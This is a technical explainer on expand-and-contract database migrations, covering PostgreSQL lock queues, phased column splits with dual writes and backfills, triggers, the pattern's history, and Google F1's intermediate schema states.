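# Expand-and-contract database migrations: splitting risky changes into reversible steps

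## Why can a live database not be changed in one step?

Expand-and-contract changes the structure of a database while programs continue to use it. Engineers add the new structure beside the old one, move data and programs to it, and then remove the old structure. This takes several deployments instead of a single command because of how that command would affect a database in use.

A relational database keeps data in tables. Each column in a table holds one kind of value, and each row holds the data for one item, such as a user, order or invoice. A column may allow null, which marks a missing value. The schema is the declared structure of the database: its tables, columns, types, indexes and constraints. An index is an extra structure, derived from a table, that makes lookups fast. A constraint restricts the values a table may hold. For example, a NOT NULL constraint on a column makes the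 database reject any row with no value there. The *Glossary* in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, also gives "schema" a narrower meaning, a namespace inside a database, but engineers who talk about schema changes nearly always mean the wider one.

Programs communicate with such a database in a language called SQL. SQL commands that change the database's structure, such as CREATE TABLE, ALTER TABLE and DROP TABLE, are called data definition statements. A migration is a script that changes the schema, the data or both. A transaction groups several commands so that they all succeed or all fail, and their effects are invisible to other sessions until the transaction commits. Many databases also have replicas, which are copies on other servers that apply every change made on the main server, called the primary, and handle some of the reads.

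Take a website with a `users` table. Its `name` column holds values such as "Ada Lovelace", and the company now wants `first_name` and `last_name` instead. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) works through the same change on Microsoft's own database. In PostgreSQL the whole job fits into one short migration:

```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN first_name text, ADD COLUMN last_name text;
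UPDATE users SET
  first_name = split_part(name, ' ', 1),
  last_name  = substr(name, strpos(name || ' ', ' ') + 1);
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN name;
COMMIT;
```

Changing the database in one step causes problems when the site has to stay open. If the site can close for an hour, the team can simply stop the program, run the script and start the new version.

### Two versions of the program, one table

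A busy website runs many copies of its program on many machines. To install a new version without taking the site down, operators use a rolling deployment, replacing a few copies at a time. This is the default method in Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across a group of machines. According to Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, the default settings allow at most a quarter of the intended copies to be missing at any moment, and at most a quarter more than intended to run. The site stays up because old and new copies serve visitors together. All of them use the same database.

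If the team runs the migration first, the `name` column disappears for every copy of the program at once, and each old copy that sends `SELECT name FROM users` gets an error. Sign-ups also fail, because the old program tries to insert a value into a column that no longer exists. If the team installs the new program first, the new copies fail because they query `first_name`, which does not exist yet, while the old copies keep working.

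Nobody can deploy a program and its database schema at the same instant, as Barnett explains in *Backward compatible database changes*, written for the database company PlanetScale. If each depends on the other, the site produces errors until the slower one catches up. On a large table that can take a long time, and Barnett says a migration can last anywhere from 30 seconds to more than a day.

A plain rename fails in the same way. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* manual page, renaming a column has no effect on the stored data. Yet GitLab's engineering guide *Avoiding downtime in migrations* warns that the standard way of renaming a column requires downtime, because running programs may still use the old name. GitLab's software for storing and testing code is especially exposed because it runs on Ruby on Rails, a web framework whose database library loads the list of columns at startup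 and keeps it in memory. Dropping a column can therefore break a running copy even if its code never mentions that column.

GitLab's *Backwards compatibility across updates* warns that old and new versions often run side by side for several hours during a rolling deployment, and tells engineers to treat this mixed state as carefully as a permanent one. In its simplified example with three machines, the migration runs after an hour, the first machine switches to the new version at 75 minutes and the last at 120. For almost an hour, at least one old copy works against the new schema. In a real deployment, three groups of GitLab's machines started updating at around the same time and took 8, 21 and 54 minutes to finish. In the gap, updated machines saved a build setting in a new format and machines still on the old version passed it on wrongly, so customers' builds failed even though no column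 had been renamed.

Programs other than the website may also read `users`. Microsoft lists reports, exports, scheduled jobs, notebooks and other services that may still refer to the old column. A rolling deployment of the website doesn't update them, so their old versions stay in use until their owners change them.

### How a brief ALTER can stop every query

Farries (2024), in *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue*, divides migration failures into two classes. The more familiar class is incompatible changes, and the other is migrations that lock something for too long, which can happen even when every program would work with the new schema.

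A lock lets one process limit or prevent access by others. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, PostgreSQL has eight lock modes for tables, and the only real difference between them is which modes each conflicts with. A SELECT takes the weakest, ACCESS SHARE, and an INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE takes ROW EXCLUSIVE. Neither of these modes conflicts with itself or the other, so thousands of readers and writers can use one table at once. ACCESS EXCLUSIVE conflicts with all eight modes, including itself, and is the only mode that blocks an ordinary SELECT. ALTER TABLE takes this lock unless the manual notes a weaker one for the particular change.

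Adding an empty `first_name` column needs the lock only for a moment, because PostgreSQL does not have to rewrite any rows. The danger lies in the wait beforehand. PostgreSQL serves lock requests in order of arrival, as The Build's *OK sometimes you can lock tables* explains, so an ALTER that cannot start yet holds up everything behind it. Here is how that might play out on the `users` table:

| Second | What happens | Effect on the `users` table |
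|---|---|---|
| 0 | A report starts a SELECT that will take 30 seconds | The report holds ACCESS SHARE; other queries run normally |
| 5 | The migration sends ALTER TABLE to add `first_name` | The ALTER conflicts with the report and waits |
| 6 | A visitor logs in, which needs a SELECT | The SELECT waits behind the ALTER, though it does not conflict with the report |
| 7 | A visitor signs up, which needs an INSERT | The INSERT waits too |
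| 30 | The report ends | The ALTER gets its lock and finishes within milliseconds |
| Just after 30 | The lock is free again | The waiting queries run |

If the site sends 200 queries a second to this table, about 5,000 are waiting by second 30. Neither the report nor the ALTER did any harm by itself, but together they froze the site for visitors for 25 seconds. With an hour-long report, the freeze could last an hour, because PostgreSQL by default waits indefinitely for a lock.

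A schema change can block reads even when no query is slow. Samokhvalov (2021), in *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this*, reproduced the problem with three sessions on a table of one row. The first session opened a transaction, read the row and stayed idle. The second tried to add a NOT NULL constraint and had to wait, because a transaction normally keeps its locks until it ends. The third tried to read the row and hung. Samokhvalov's output shows the sessions in that state for more than fourteen hours. Samokhvalov, a PostgreSQL specialist, had worked with the database for more than ten years before learning about this problem. Handshake's *PostgreSQL and lock queue* describes an outage at the recruitment site in which a long-running read blocked a migration, which in turn blocked all reads on the `users` table. The site recovered when the engineers aborted the migration.

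The usual remedy is a setting called `lock_timeout`, which limits how long a command may wait for a lock. With the one-second limit that Farries demonstrates, PostgreSQL would cancel the ALTER in the timeline above at second 6, and the queue would clear. The migration then has to try again later, because PostgreSQL does not retry automatically. Samokhvalov combines a limit of 50 milliseconds with random pauses that tend to grow after each failure. In the run he shows, the ALTER succeeded on the twelfth attempt, after about half a minute. Without these pauses, queries that normally take 0.1 milliseconds would take nearly 50 on average, because most of them would arrive while an ALTER was waiting.

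An ALTER in the lock queue has to wait only for the queries that started before it. If it instead had to check that the table was free before starting, that check could fail forever on a busy table, since some short query nearly always holds a lock.

A timeout cannot shorten the work that follows once the ALTER has its lock. Changing a column's type normally makes PostgreSQL rewrite the whole table and its indexes, which can take a long time and temporarily needs up to twice the disk space. The short script for `users` has the same problem. Its first ALTER takes an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock, and the transaction holds that lock until COMMIT, including while the UPDATE goes through every row. If the UPDATE takes 20 minutes, nobody can read or write `users` during that time.

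Committing after each command means the UPDATE no longer runs under the lock, but it also lets other sessions see the intermediate stages, including a table where `first_name` exists but is still empty. The programs must work correctly with each one.

### Why programs go back and data does not

When a new version of a program causes problems, operators reinstall the previous one. Kubernetes keeps ten old revisions by default, and operators can return to any of them with a single command. This works because each version is a fixed set of files that doesn't change while a newer version runs.

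A database has no such fixed earlier version to return to, because people keep writing to it. Suppose the team drops `name` at noon and finds a fault at three. A backup from noon still contains the column, but it lacks three hours of sign-ups and password changes. Rebuilding `name` from the two new columns avoids that loss, but it works only if the split kept all the information, which is hard with names. Microsoft warns about prefixes, suffixes, compound surnames and single-word names. The script above would also store "Nagy" as the first name of "Nagy Anna", a Hungarian name written with the family name first. After Anna Nagy corrects the entry, joining the columns gives "Anna Nagy", and the order she originally typed is lost.

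The one-step change also means that operators can't go back to a working previous version of the program. With `name` gone, that version starts normally but fails on its first query to `users`. Barnett says a main benefit of working in stages is that operators can return to older code as long as the schema remains compatible with it.

### Additive, compatible and destructive changes

The care a change needs depends on how it affects the data and the programs already running. An additive change creates something that no running program uses yet, such as an empty `first_name` column. Microsoft makes the new columns nullable so that existing rows and old programs don't need to supply values for them. GitLab considers adding a table safe because no code uses it yet.

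A compatible change alters existing structure in a way that both the old and new programs can work with, such as removing a NOT NULL constraint from `name`. The old program always supplies a name, so the removal doesn't affect it. The new program will at some point stop writing to the column, and its inserts would then fail if the constraint were still in force and the column had no default value. A reader made this point in a comment on Microsoft's article, and added that other processes might break on a null they had never had to handle. The change is therefore known to be compatible only with programs that somebody has checked.

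A destructive change removes data or structure, or makes running programs fail. Dropping the `name` column does all three. Renaming it is also destructive, even though it keeps every value, because programs that use the old name fail immediately.

The SQL alone does not show which class a change belongs to. GitLab describes a migration that only added a column, but with a NOT NULL constraint and no default value. Tests passed on the company's "canary" machines, a small group that receives each release early, because the new code filled in the column. The other production machines still ran the old code, which did not fill it in, so users could no longer create release entries. Removing an index can also be risky, even though an engineer can rebuild it. PostgreSQL counts index use separately on each server, as PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) points out, so an index that appears idle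 on the primary may be serving a busy query on a replica.

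## How does expand, migrate and contract split a change?

The short script for `users` combined an additive change, a long data update and a destructive change in one transaction. Expand, migrate and contract splits them into separate steps, and the destructive change runs only after every program has stopped using what it removes.

Splitting `name` into `first_name` and `last_name` this way takes six steps: add the new columns, write to old and new columns together, copy the existing data, switch reads, stop writing the old column, and drop it. Adding the columns is the expand phase, dropping the old one is the contract phase, and the four steps between them are the migrate phase. Strong Migrations, a tool that checks Ruby on Rails migrations for dangerous operations before they run, recommends the same six steps for changing a column's type. Along the way the team deploys three new versions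 of the program, so four versions matter in all:

| Program version | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `name` | `name` |
| Dual-write | `name` | `name`, `first_name`, `last_name` |
| New-read | `first_name`, `last_name` | `name`, `first_name`, `last_name` |
| Final | `first_name`, `last_name` | `first_name`, `last_name` |

### Step 1: add the columns

```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN first_name text, ADD COLUMN last_name text;
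```

The original version of the program keeps running after new columns are added, so it has to tolerate them. Wealthfront's *No Downtime Database Schema Changes* (2010) assumes that programs list their columns explicitly. Code that relies on the order of columns in `SELECT *` may break when a column is added.

The new columns accept nulls, and must keep accepting them for a while after the last copy of the old version has stopped. Grzejszczak (2016) points out in *Zero Downtime Deployment with a Database* that operators may have to bring the old version back, and a NOT NULL constraint would then make its inserts fail.

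To verify the step, the team checks that the columns exist on every production database and that sign-ups still succeed. To undo it, the team drops the two empty columns.

### Step 2: write to both

Once the columns exist everywhere, the team deploys the dual-write version. Visitors still see a single box for their full name. When someone saves a name, the program splits the text and stores all three values in one statement:

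```sql
UPDATE users
SET name = 'Ada King', first_name = 'Ada', last_name = 'King'
WHERE id = 42;
```

Because one statement writes all three columns, they change together or not at all. Nothing reads the new columns yet, so a mistake in the splitting code does not change what visitors see. Prisma's *Using the expand and contract pattern for schema changes* recommends testing the new structure with real writes during this period. The team can compare the three columns in rows saved since the deployment.

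Undoing the step means reinstalling the original version, which updates only `name`, so the new columns gradually go out of date.

The same thing happens on a small scale during the rolling deployment. Suppose a dual-write copy stores "Ada Lovelace" in all three columns, and ten minutes later an original copy handles her change to "Ada King". The original copy updates only `name`, so `last_name` still holds "Lovelace". Jaydeep warns in *Zero downtime PostgreSQL migration* that an old program that saves whole rows from objects it loaded earlier can also put a null or an outdated value in the new column, even when the user has changed something unrelated.

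### Step 3: copy the existing data

The backfill can start once the last original copy has stopped. It works through the table in ranges of `id`:

```sql
UPDATE users
SET first_name = split_part(name, ' ', 1),
    last_name  = substr(name, strpos(name || ' ', ' ') + 1)
WHERE id BETWEEN 1 AND 5000
  AND (first_name IS DISTINCT FROM split_part(name, ' ', 1)
    OR last_name  IS DISTINCT FROM
       substr(name, strpos(name || ' ', ' ') + 1));
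```

`IS DISTINCT FROM` means "differs from" and treats null as an ordinary value, so the statement fills empty columns and repairs outdated ones, such as Ada's. Microsoft's backfill selects only rows in which a new column is null, so it would skip her row. It also repeats until it finds no more such rows, so a user with a null in the old column would keep it running forever. Working through ranges of `id` avoids this because the backfill stops after the last range, whatever nulls remain.

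Backfilling ten million rows in batches of 5,000 means 2,000 batches, which take about 17 minutes at half a second each. Pausing for half a second after each batch, to leave room for other work, doubles that to about 33 minutes. A single UPDATE of the whole table might also take 17 minutes, but PostgreSQL locks each row that an UPDATE changes until the transaction ends, so someone whose row was updated early could wait nearly 17 minutes to save a new e-mail address. With batches, the wait is half a second at most. If the backfill crashes, the team loses one batch and continues from there.

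Dual writes have to start before the backfill because the backfill processes each row only once. If the team ran the backfill from 12:00 to 12:17 and deployed the dual-write version at 13:00, the original version would keep running for 43 minutes after the backfill ended. With visitors adding or changing 20 names a minute, that would leave about 860 rows with empty or outdated new columns, and more would be missed during the backfill itself and the rolling deployment. Prisma notes that some teams prefer to copy the data before changing the program. They then need a second pass to complete the copy once dual writing has begun.

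Even in the right order, a backfill can overwrite a newer value. This happens when a separate program reads a row, splits the name and writes the result back:

| Moment | Backfill program | Website | Row 42 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "Ada Lovelace" from `name` | | New columns still null |
| 2 | | Saves "Ada King" | All three columns correct |
| 3 | Writes "Ada" and "Lovelace" | | `name` is "Ada King", `last_name` is "Lovelace" |

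Nobody sees the error until the website starts to read `last_name`. The UPDATE above avoids the race because the database reads and writes the row in one operation. With PostgreSQL's default settings, if another transaction is changing the row, the UPDATE waits for that transaction to finish, checks the condition again and computes the new values from the current `name`.

Some names need more elaborate splitting than SQL can reasonably do. In that case the backfill program can make its write depend on the value it read:

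```sql
UPDATE users SET first_name = 'Ada', last_name = 'Lovelace'
WHERE id = 42 AND name = 'Ada Lovelace';
```

If Ada has changed her name in the meantime, the statement matches no row, and the program reads her row again. Grzejszczak suggests giving each entry a version number and never overwriting a higher one. His sample script leaves the check out, as he acknowledges in its comments.

To verify the backfill, the team counts the rows that still meet the `IS DISTINCT FROM` condition. A count of zero means the rule ran on every row, but the rule could still be wrong. Prisma's example of a difficult name, "Juan Carlos Ferdinand Garcia", passes this check with "Juan" as the first name and "Carlos Ferdinand Garcia" as the last name. If the team finds such errors now, it can correct the rule and run the backfill again, since nothing depends on the new columns yet.

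### Step 4: switch reads

The new-read version reads names from `first_name` and `last_name` but still writes to all three columns. Before the team deploys it, the backfill must be complete and queries on the new columns must perform reasonably well. For example, an index on `name` doesn't speed up searches by `last_name`, so `last_name` may need its own index.

Operators usually make this switch gradually, starting with a few copies of the program or a small share of visitors. *Expand/Contract* (Hodgson, 2023) mentions a more thorough check, the parallel run, in which the program reads both structures every time and compares the results.

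If something goes wrong, operators reinstall the dual-write version, which finds a current value in `name`. But if the new version shows two boxes and someone enters "Mary Ann" and "Smith", the old column receives "Mary Ann Smith", with no record of where the first name ends. If a dual-write copy later saves that row, it splits the text again and stores "Mary" and "Ann Smith". The team can avoid this by keeping the single box until no dual-write copy is running and nobody expects to go back to one.

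### Step 5: stop writing the old column

The final version supplies no value for `name`, so the team first lets the column accept nulls:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users ALTER COLUMN name DROP NOT NULL;
```

Microsoft leans towards this over a default value because a default could hide the forgotten programs the team is trying to find.

The step can start only when nothing reads `name` any more, including reports and scheduled jobs. Query Store, which records recent queries on Microsoft's database, can reveal some of the remaining readers, and application logs can reveal others. Microsoft advises against removing permission to read the column to see who complains, because that causes an outage.

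After the deployment, the application no longer updates `name`. The team leaves the column in place for a while and watches for anything that breaks. Operators can still roll back to the new-read version, because it reads only the new columns. Rolling back two versions, to the dual-write one, would show missing and outdated names unless the team first backfilled `name` from the new columns.

If a framework keeps a list of columns in memory, as Rails does, the final version must also configure it to ignore `name`. GitLab adds that setting in one release and drops the column in the next.

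### Step 6: drop the old column

```sql
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN name;
```

Every running copy must now be the final version, and no other program may refer to `name`. Barnett waits a few days without problems before deleting the old structure, and suggests renaming the column first if there is still doubt. If a forgotten program still uses the old name, it gets an error, but the data survives and the team can change the name back.

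After the DROP, the team can only rebuild `name` from a backup or from the two new columns, and may lose data either way.

### The compatibility rule

Why these six steps in this order? Call the state of the database after the *i*-th change *Sᵢ*, and let *Rᵢ* be the set of program versions that may be running while the database is in that state. *Rᵢ* includes any version that operators want to be able to reinstall. The rule is then:

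> For every *i*, and for every version *p* in *Rᵢ*, *p* works with *Sᵢ*.

A schema change can cause incorrect behavior without producing an error. In Wealthfront's example, a new column, `is_validated`, records whether a user has confirmed an e-mail address. The old version of the program treated every address as confirmed, so the column needs to default to true. A default of false would be equally valid in SQL, but the new version would then treat the address of anyone who had signed up through the old version as unconfirmed.

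The state also has to include the data. The new-read version runs without a single error on empty columns, but it shows visitors blank names. With the backfill as a separate change, the database passes through five states:

| State of the database | Original | Dual-write | New-read | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only `name` exists | **must work** | queries fail | queries fail | queries fail |
| New columns exist, not yet filled | **must work** | **must work** | shows blank names | sign-ups fail |
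| New columns filled | lets new columns go out of date | **must work** | **must work** | sign-ups fail |
| `name` may be null | lets new columns go out of date | may show missing or outdated names | **must work** | **must work** |
| `name` dropped | queries fail | queries fail | queries fail | **must work** |

Each version has to work with two neighbouring states, and no state has to support more than two versions. At each step, the team changes either the program or the database, never both, which moves one cell down or to the right in the table. Skipping a version in a deployment or changing the schema too early would lead to one of the other cells.

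The table also shows how far operators can roll back. Grzejszczak limits rollback to one version because he thinks keeping code and database compatible for longer would be extremely difficult and costly. When a release fails, he rolls back only the code and never reverses the database changes.

He saves a deployment by merging the dual-write and new-read versions of his program. The merged version writes both columns and reads the new one, falling back to the old one when the new one is null. DORA's *Database change management*, from a research programme on software delivery, recommends the same approach for splitting an address column. The program can then use the new structure before the backfill finishes, and it moves each row's data across when someone edits that row.

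The merged version can show outdated values because its fallback only handles nulls. If an original copy changes Ada's name to "Ada King" during the rolling deployment, the merged version still finds "Lovelace" in the new column and shows it, whereas the dual-write version would have read "Ada King" from `name`. Grzejszczak acknowledges the problem and proposes running another copying script once every machine runs the new version. He adds that until the copying is done, any query that counts or searches by the new column can also give wrong results.

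### Dual writes or triggers?

All of this assumes that the team can change every program that writes to `users`. When other teams own some of those programs, a trigger can do the second write. A trigger is a piece of code inside the database that runs whenever a row changes:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION split_user_name() RETURNS trigger AS $$
BEGIN
  IF TG_OP = 'INSERT' OR NEW.name IS DISTINCT FROM OLD.name THEN
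    NEW.first_name := split_part(NEW.name, ' ', 1);
    NEW.last_name  := substr(NEW.name, strpos(NEW.name || ' ', ' ') + 1);
  END IF;
  RETURN NEW;
END $$ LANGUAGE plpgsql;

CREATE TRIGGER sync_name BEFORE INSERT OR UPDATE ON users
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION split_user_name();
```

This trigger also runs for writes from the original version, so the backfill can start while copies of that version are still in use, and none of them can leave Ada with an outdated surname. For a plain rename, where the new column holds an exact copy of the old one, a program seems to have no advantage over the trigger.

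A trigger is riskier in the name split because it can overwrite correct data. Suppose that after step 4, someone enters "Mary Ann" and "Smith", and the new-read version writes all three columns correctly. The new value in `name` fires the trigger, which splits the name again and replaces the first name with "Mary". The team would have to remove or rewrite the trigger before deploying that version, while other programs may still depend on it.

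Microsoft generally prefers dual writes in the program, because the program has the information needed to convert the data and the temporary code stays visible. It reserves triggers for tables that several applications write to directly, when the team cannot update all those applications at once. Educative's *Cleanup and Deploy Like the Pros* describes triggers as temporary "shims" to be deleted in a separate migration once every copy of the program runs the new code.

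### Where the pattern comes from

The early literature favoured triggers because it was written with large companies and their shared databases in mind. In 2002 Pramod Sadalage and Peter Schuh proposed a deprecation period, during which a database supports the old and new schemas side by side. Agile Data's *Database Refactoring* credits them with the idea but uses the term "transition period" instead. Its example is a database used by 100 systems, each with its own team and release schedule. No team could require the other 99 to write to two columns.

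*Refactoring Databases* (Ambler and Sadalage, 2006) develops the idea in detail, using an example that moves a `Balance` column from a customer table to an account table. Two triggers, one for each direction, keep the copies equal. The main difference from the six steps above is that each application uses either the old column or the new one but never both, whereas two of the four program versions in those steps handle both structures. Ambler and Sadalage expect a typical transition to last several quarters or even years, and they give the triggers the same removal date as the old column.

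Michael Nygard applied similar thinking to ordinary releases in *Release It!* (2007). The blogger screamingtiger's notes on the book, *18.4 Releases Shouldn't Hurt* (2010), summarize the first phase, "expansion", as adding new tables, columns and web addresses early, while the old code still runs. After the release, the team removes what nothing refers to any more and adds the constraints that would have broken the old version, such as NOT NULL on `first_name`.

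Programmers arrived at the same structure while working on a different problem. In the conference talk *The Limited Red Society*, Kerievsky (2010) looked for ways to shorten the time in which code fails to compile or pass its tests, and demonstrated "parallel change". According to Needham's (2010) notes, also titled *The Limited Red Society*, the programmer builds a second implementation next to the first and gradually moves the code that uses the first over to the second. One listener objected that small steps often take much longer than one big leap. Kerievsky replied that the choice depends on the risk, and that small steps make it much easier to back out when a change gets out of hand.

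In 2014 Danilo Sato described parallel change, also called "expand and contract", on Martin Fowler's website and divided it into expand, migrate and contract phases. His definition covers any interface that other programs use, including database schemas. Santos, in *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, credits Kerievsky with the original idea. That may be fair for program code, but database specialists had been running old and new schemas in parallel for eight years by the time of the talk.

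### Prisma's two-step form

Authors divide much the same work into different numbers of steps. Hodgson counts four, while a guide from Prisma, which makes a database library, has seven because it lists testing as a separate step. Hodgson estimates that the whole sequence takes an hour or two for a practised team that can deploy at will, and a month or two for a team that deploys every two weeks. He advises teams that can tolerate downtime to consider stopping the system instead.

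A newer guide, Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations*, uses only two migrations. In its example, a `status` column with values such as "Draft" and "Published" replaces a true-or-false column, `published`, in a table of blog posts. The first migration adds `status` with the default "Draft" and sets it to "Published" for every post already public. The team then changes the program to use `status`, waits until nothing reads or writes `published`, and drops that column in the second migration.

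On PostgreSQL the first migration runs as a single transaction, so the new column and its data are committed together or not at all. Prisma checks before the backfill whether any rows need changing, and afterwards whether any remain. Using a single transaction is convenient for a small table, but it locks a large one for a long time, as the original script for `users` did. If 10 million posts needed changing at the speed assumed earlier, nobody could read or write the table for about 17 minutes.

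The guide also has no dual-write step, and in a rolling deployment that omission matters more. If an author publishes a post through an old copy of the program after the backfill, the copy sets `published` to true but leaves `status` at "Draft", so new copies leave the post out when they list published ones. If an author uses a new copy to turn a public post back into a draft, the copy sets `status` to "Draft" but leaves `published` at true, so old copies still show the post.

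Both rows now hold true and "Draft", but the first post should be public and the second should not. Running the backfill again would repair the first row and wrongly publish the second post. Deploying a dual-write version between the two migrations would have prevented the second error by keeping `published` current. The first error could still occur while copies of the original version were running, but a backfill after the last copy stopped would repair it.

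## Why must servers pass through intermediate schema states?

During a rolling deployment, old and new versions of a program use the same database. The same situation arises inside a distributed database, which runs on many servers. Each server keeps its own copy of the schema in memory, and the servers do not all load a new schema at the same moment. Even adding an index, which requires no program changes, can therefore corrupt data.

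Google ran into this problem with F1, the database behind its advertising business, AdWords. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins et al., 2013) describes the solution and proves that it works. F1's servers translate SQL into reads and writes on Spanner, a key-value store they all share, and store no rows themselves. Each column value in a row has its own key, and so does each index entry. Servers start and stop, and F1 has no reliable list of those running, so it cannot switch them all to a new schema at once. Google also could not lock even one column while building an index, because any downtime cost it revenue.

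### How two servers corrupt an index

Suppose engineers add an index on `last_name` to the `users` table. Server B has loaded the new schema, but server A has not.

| What the servers do | What the shared store then holds | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B inserts Ada King as row 42, then A deletes row 42 | An index entry for "King" but no row 42 | A search that reads only the index returns a deleted user |
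| A inserts Ada King as row 42 | Row 42 but no index entry | When B looks up "King" in the index, it finds nobody |

Rae and colleagues call a leftover index entry "orphan data" and a missing one an "integrity anomaly". A single update can cause both. If A changes "King" to "Lovelace", the index keeps the entry for the old surname and has none for the new one.

The damage remains after A loads the new schema. A backfill at that point would add the missing entries, because it goes through the rows and creates an entry for each. It would not find the orphaned entry, whose row no longer exists.

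### The four states of an index

F1 avoids both errors by adding two states between "absent" and "public", the ordinary state of an index in use. They determine what a server does to the index when it handles a row:

| State | Insert a row | Change a surname | Delete a row | Use the index for searches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Adds no entry | Leaves the index alone | Leaves the index alone | No |
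| Delete-only | Adds no entry | Removes the old entry, adds none | Removes the entry | No |
| Write-only | Adds an entry | Replaces the entry | Removes the entry | No |
| Public | Adds an entry | Replaces the entry | Removes the entry | Yes |

**Moving from absent to delete-only** is safe because neither kind of server creates index entries, so the index stays empty. The step is useful because afterwards every server will remove stale entries, even those another server created.

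As servers move from the delete-only state to the write-only state, they begin adding index entries. If a write-only server inserts a row for Ada King and a delete-only server then deletes it, the delete-only server also removes the index entry. A server still in the absent state would have left that entry orphaned. Delete-only servers still insert rows without index entries, which is harmless as long as no search uses the index.

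Once every server is in the write-only state, a background job backfills entries for the rows that lack them. If it started earlier, a delete-only server could insert a row in a part of the table that the job had already covered, leaving that row without an entry. Dual writes have to start before a backfill for the same reason. F1's job also skips any row that a user's transaction has changed since the job began, so it cannot replace newer data with older.

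When an index moves from write-only to public, some servers start searching it while the rest, still in write-only, continue to update it, so it stays complete. If the index went directly from delete-only to public, servers still in delete-only could insert rows without adding index entries, and servers searching the index would miss those rows.

An optional column needs only the delete-only intermediate state, because rows can lack a value and so need no backfill. A new constraint needs only the write-only state, in which servers apply it to new writes while a job checks the existing rows. To remove an index, F1 goes through the states in reverse and deletes the index entries once every server is in the delete-only state.

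Splitting `name` needed no delete-only step because PostgreSQL keeps all the columns of a row together. When an old program deletes a user, it also removes `first_name`, even though its code never mentions that column. If the team moved names to a separate table, the old program would delete the user and leave the name behind, unless the database had a rule for deleting both.

### How leases keep servers in step

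Each schema state is safe only alongside the states immediately before and after it. All servers must therefore reach one state before any moves on to the next, as Jaffray (2026) explains in *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1*, an explanation of the paper of the same title. At most two versions of the schema are then in use at any time. This is the minimum, because servers that change at different times will always run different versions for a while.

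F1 enforces the limit without a list of running servers. It keeps the current schema at a fixed place in the shared store, and each server holds a lease on its copy, typically for several minutes. A server renews its lease by reading the schema again. If it cannot renew, it shuts down, and Google's cluster software restarts it on a healthy machine. F1 publishes at most one new schema per lease period, so by the time the next one appears, every server either has the current schema or cannot commit anything.

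With a five-minute lease, F1 could publish the delete-only schema at 12:00, the write-only schema just after 12:05, and start the backfill just after 12:10. If the backfill took half an hour, the public schema could follow at about 12:40, and all servers would be using the index five minutes later. Rae and colleagues report that a change that needs no backfill typically takes 10 to 20 minutes.

Leases alone do not stop a slow write from committing under an outdated schema. A server could prepare a deletion while the index is absent from its schema, and the store could carry it out after other servers have become write-only, leaving an orphaned index entry. F1 therefore gives each write a deadline, after which Spanner will not commit it. If a write misses its deadline, the server resubmits it under the newer schema.

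### Why the whole sequence is safe

The proof needs a precise idea of a consistent database. Let *d* be the contents of the shared store and *S* a schema. Then *d* ⊨ *S* means that *d* contains everything *S* requires and nothing *S* forbids. A public index requires an entry for every row, for example, while a write-only index permits entries without requiring them. A change from *S* to *S′* preserves consistency if the following holds for every *d*:

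If the database contents *d* are consistent with both schemas *S* and *S′*, they remain consistent with both after any operation by a server using either schema.

The data must stay consistent with both schemas, even though the old one is about to disappear, because an inconsistency with the old schema can lead to a lasting inconsistency with the new one. In the first row of the corruption table, B's insertion leaves the data consistent with the new schema but not with the old one, which has no place for an index entry. A then deletes the row under the old schema and leaves the index entry behind. This makes the data inconsistent with the new schema too, and it stays that way after the change is over.

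Call the schemas with the index absent, delete-only, write-only and public *S₀*, *S₁*, *S₂* and *S₃*. The argument goes one step at a time:

1. Suppose every server uses *Sᵢ* and *d* ⊨ *Sᵢ*.
2. Before any server moves on, *d* ⊨ *Sᵢ₊₁* as well. The delete-only and write-only schemas require no entries, and before the move to public the backfill has supplied them all.
3. While servers move, only *Sᵢ* and *Sᵢ₊₁* are in use. Each operation keeps *d* consistent with both, so any number of operations in any order does too.
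4. When the last server has moved, every server uses *Sᵢ₊₁* and *d* ⊨ *Sᵢ₊₁*. This is the starting point again, one state further on.

An index goes from absent to public in three rounds. The definition of compatibility treats the two schemas alike, so the same reasoning applies in reverse to removing an index, provided that F1 deletes the index's entries before the last step. Because *S₀* and *S₃* are not compatible, the proof relies on their never being in use at the same time. It therefore depends on the leases and deadlines as much as on the states.

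### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that each server correctly carries out every operation under its own schema. Bugs in the code can break this assumption. While developing the model, Rae and colleagues found two subtle bugs in the system that Google was already running.

Consistency in this sense also doesn't depend on what the data means. A database that stores "Nagy" as Anna Nagy's first name satisfies every schema in the sequence.

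F1 does not rewrite queries to fit the schema in use. Its intermediate states make a single command such as ADD COLUMN or DROP COLUMN safe for the servers, but the team still has to apply the compatibility rule to its own programs.

Even a correct schema change can slow a database down. Rae and colleagues examined logs from about 1,500 servers over roughly ten weeks, during which Google made 19 schema changes. The median query took 2.94 milliseconds during a change, compared with 2.84 at other times, while the median write took 179 milliseconds, compared with 107. These figures come from live traffic, not a controlled experiment, so the changes may not account for the whole difference.

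### Which databases do this today?

CockroachDB, a distributed database that accepts much the same SQL as PostgreSQL, adopted the F1 states early. A design document, CockroachDB (2015), defines the `DELETE_ONLY`, `WRITE_ONLY` and `PUBLIC` states for indexes and columns. Users never have to set these states themselves. According to Cockroach Labs' *Online Schema Changes*, they run an ordinary `ALTER TABLE` or `CREATE INDEX`, and the database works through the steps in a background job. Some changes temporarily need up to three times the storage.

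With intermediate states, most schema changes lose the all-or-nothing guarantee of a transaction. To provide that guarantee, CockroachDB would have to make all its servers adopt the change before any other transaction could proceed, which would cause downtime. Cockroach Labs warns that a DROP COLUMN can lose data if it shares a transaction with another schema change that fails. The one-step script for `users` puts ADD COLUMN and DROP COLUMN in the same transaction.

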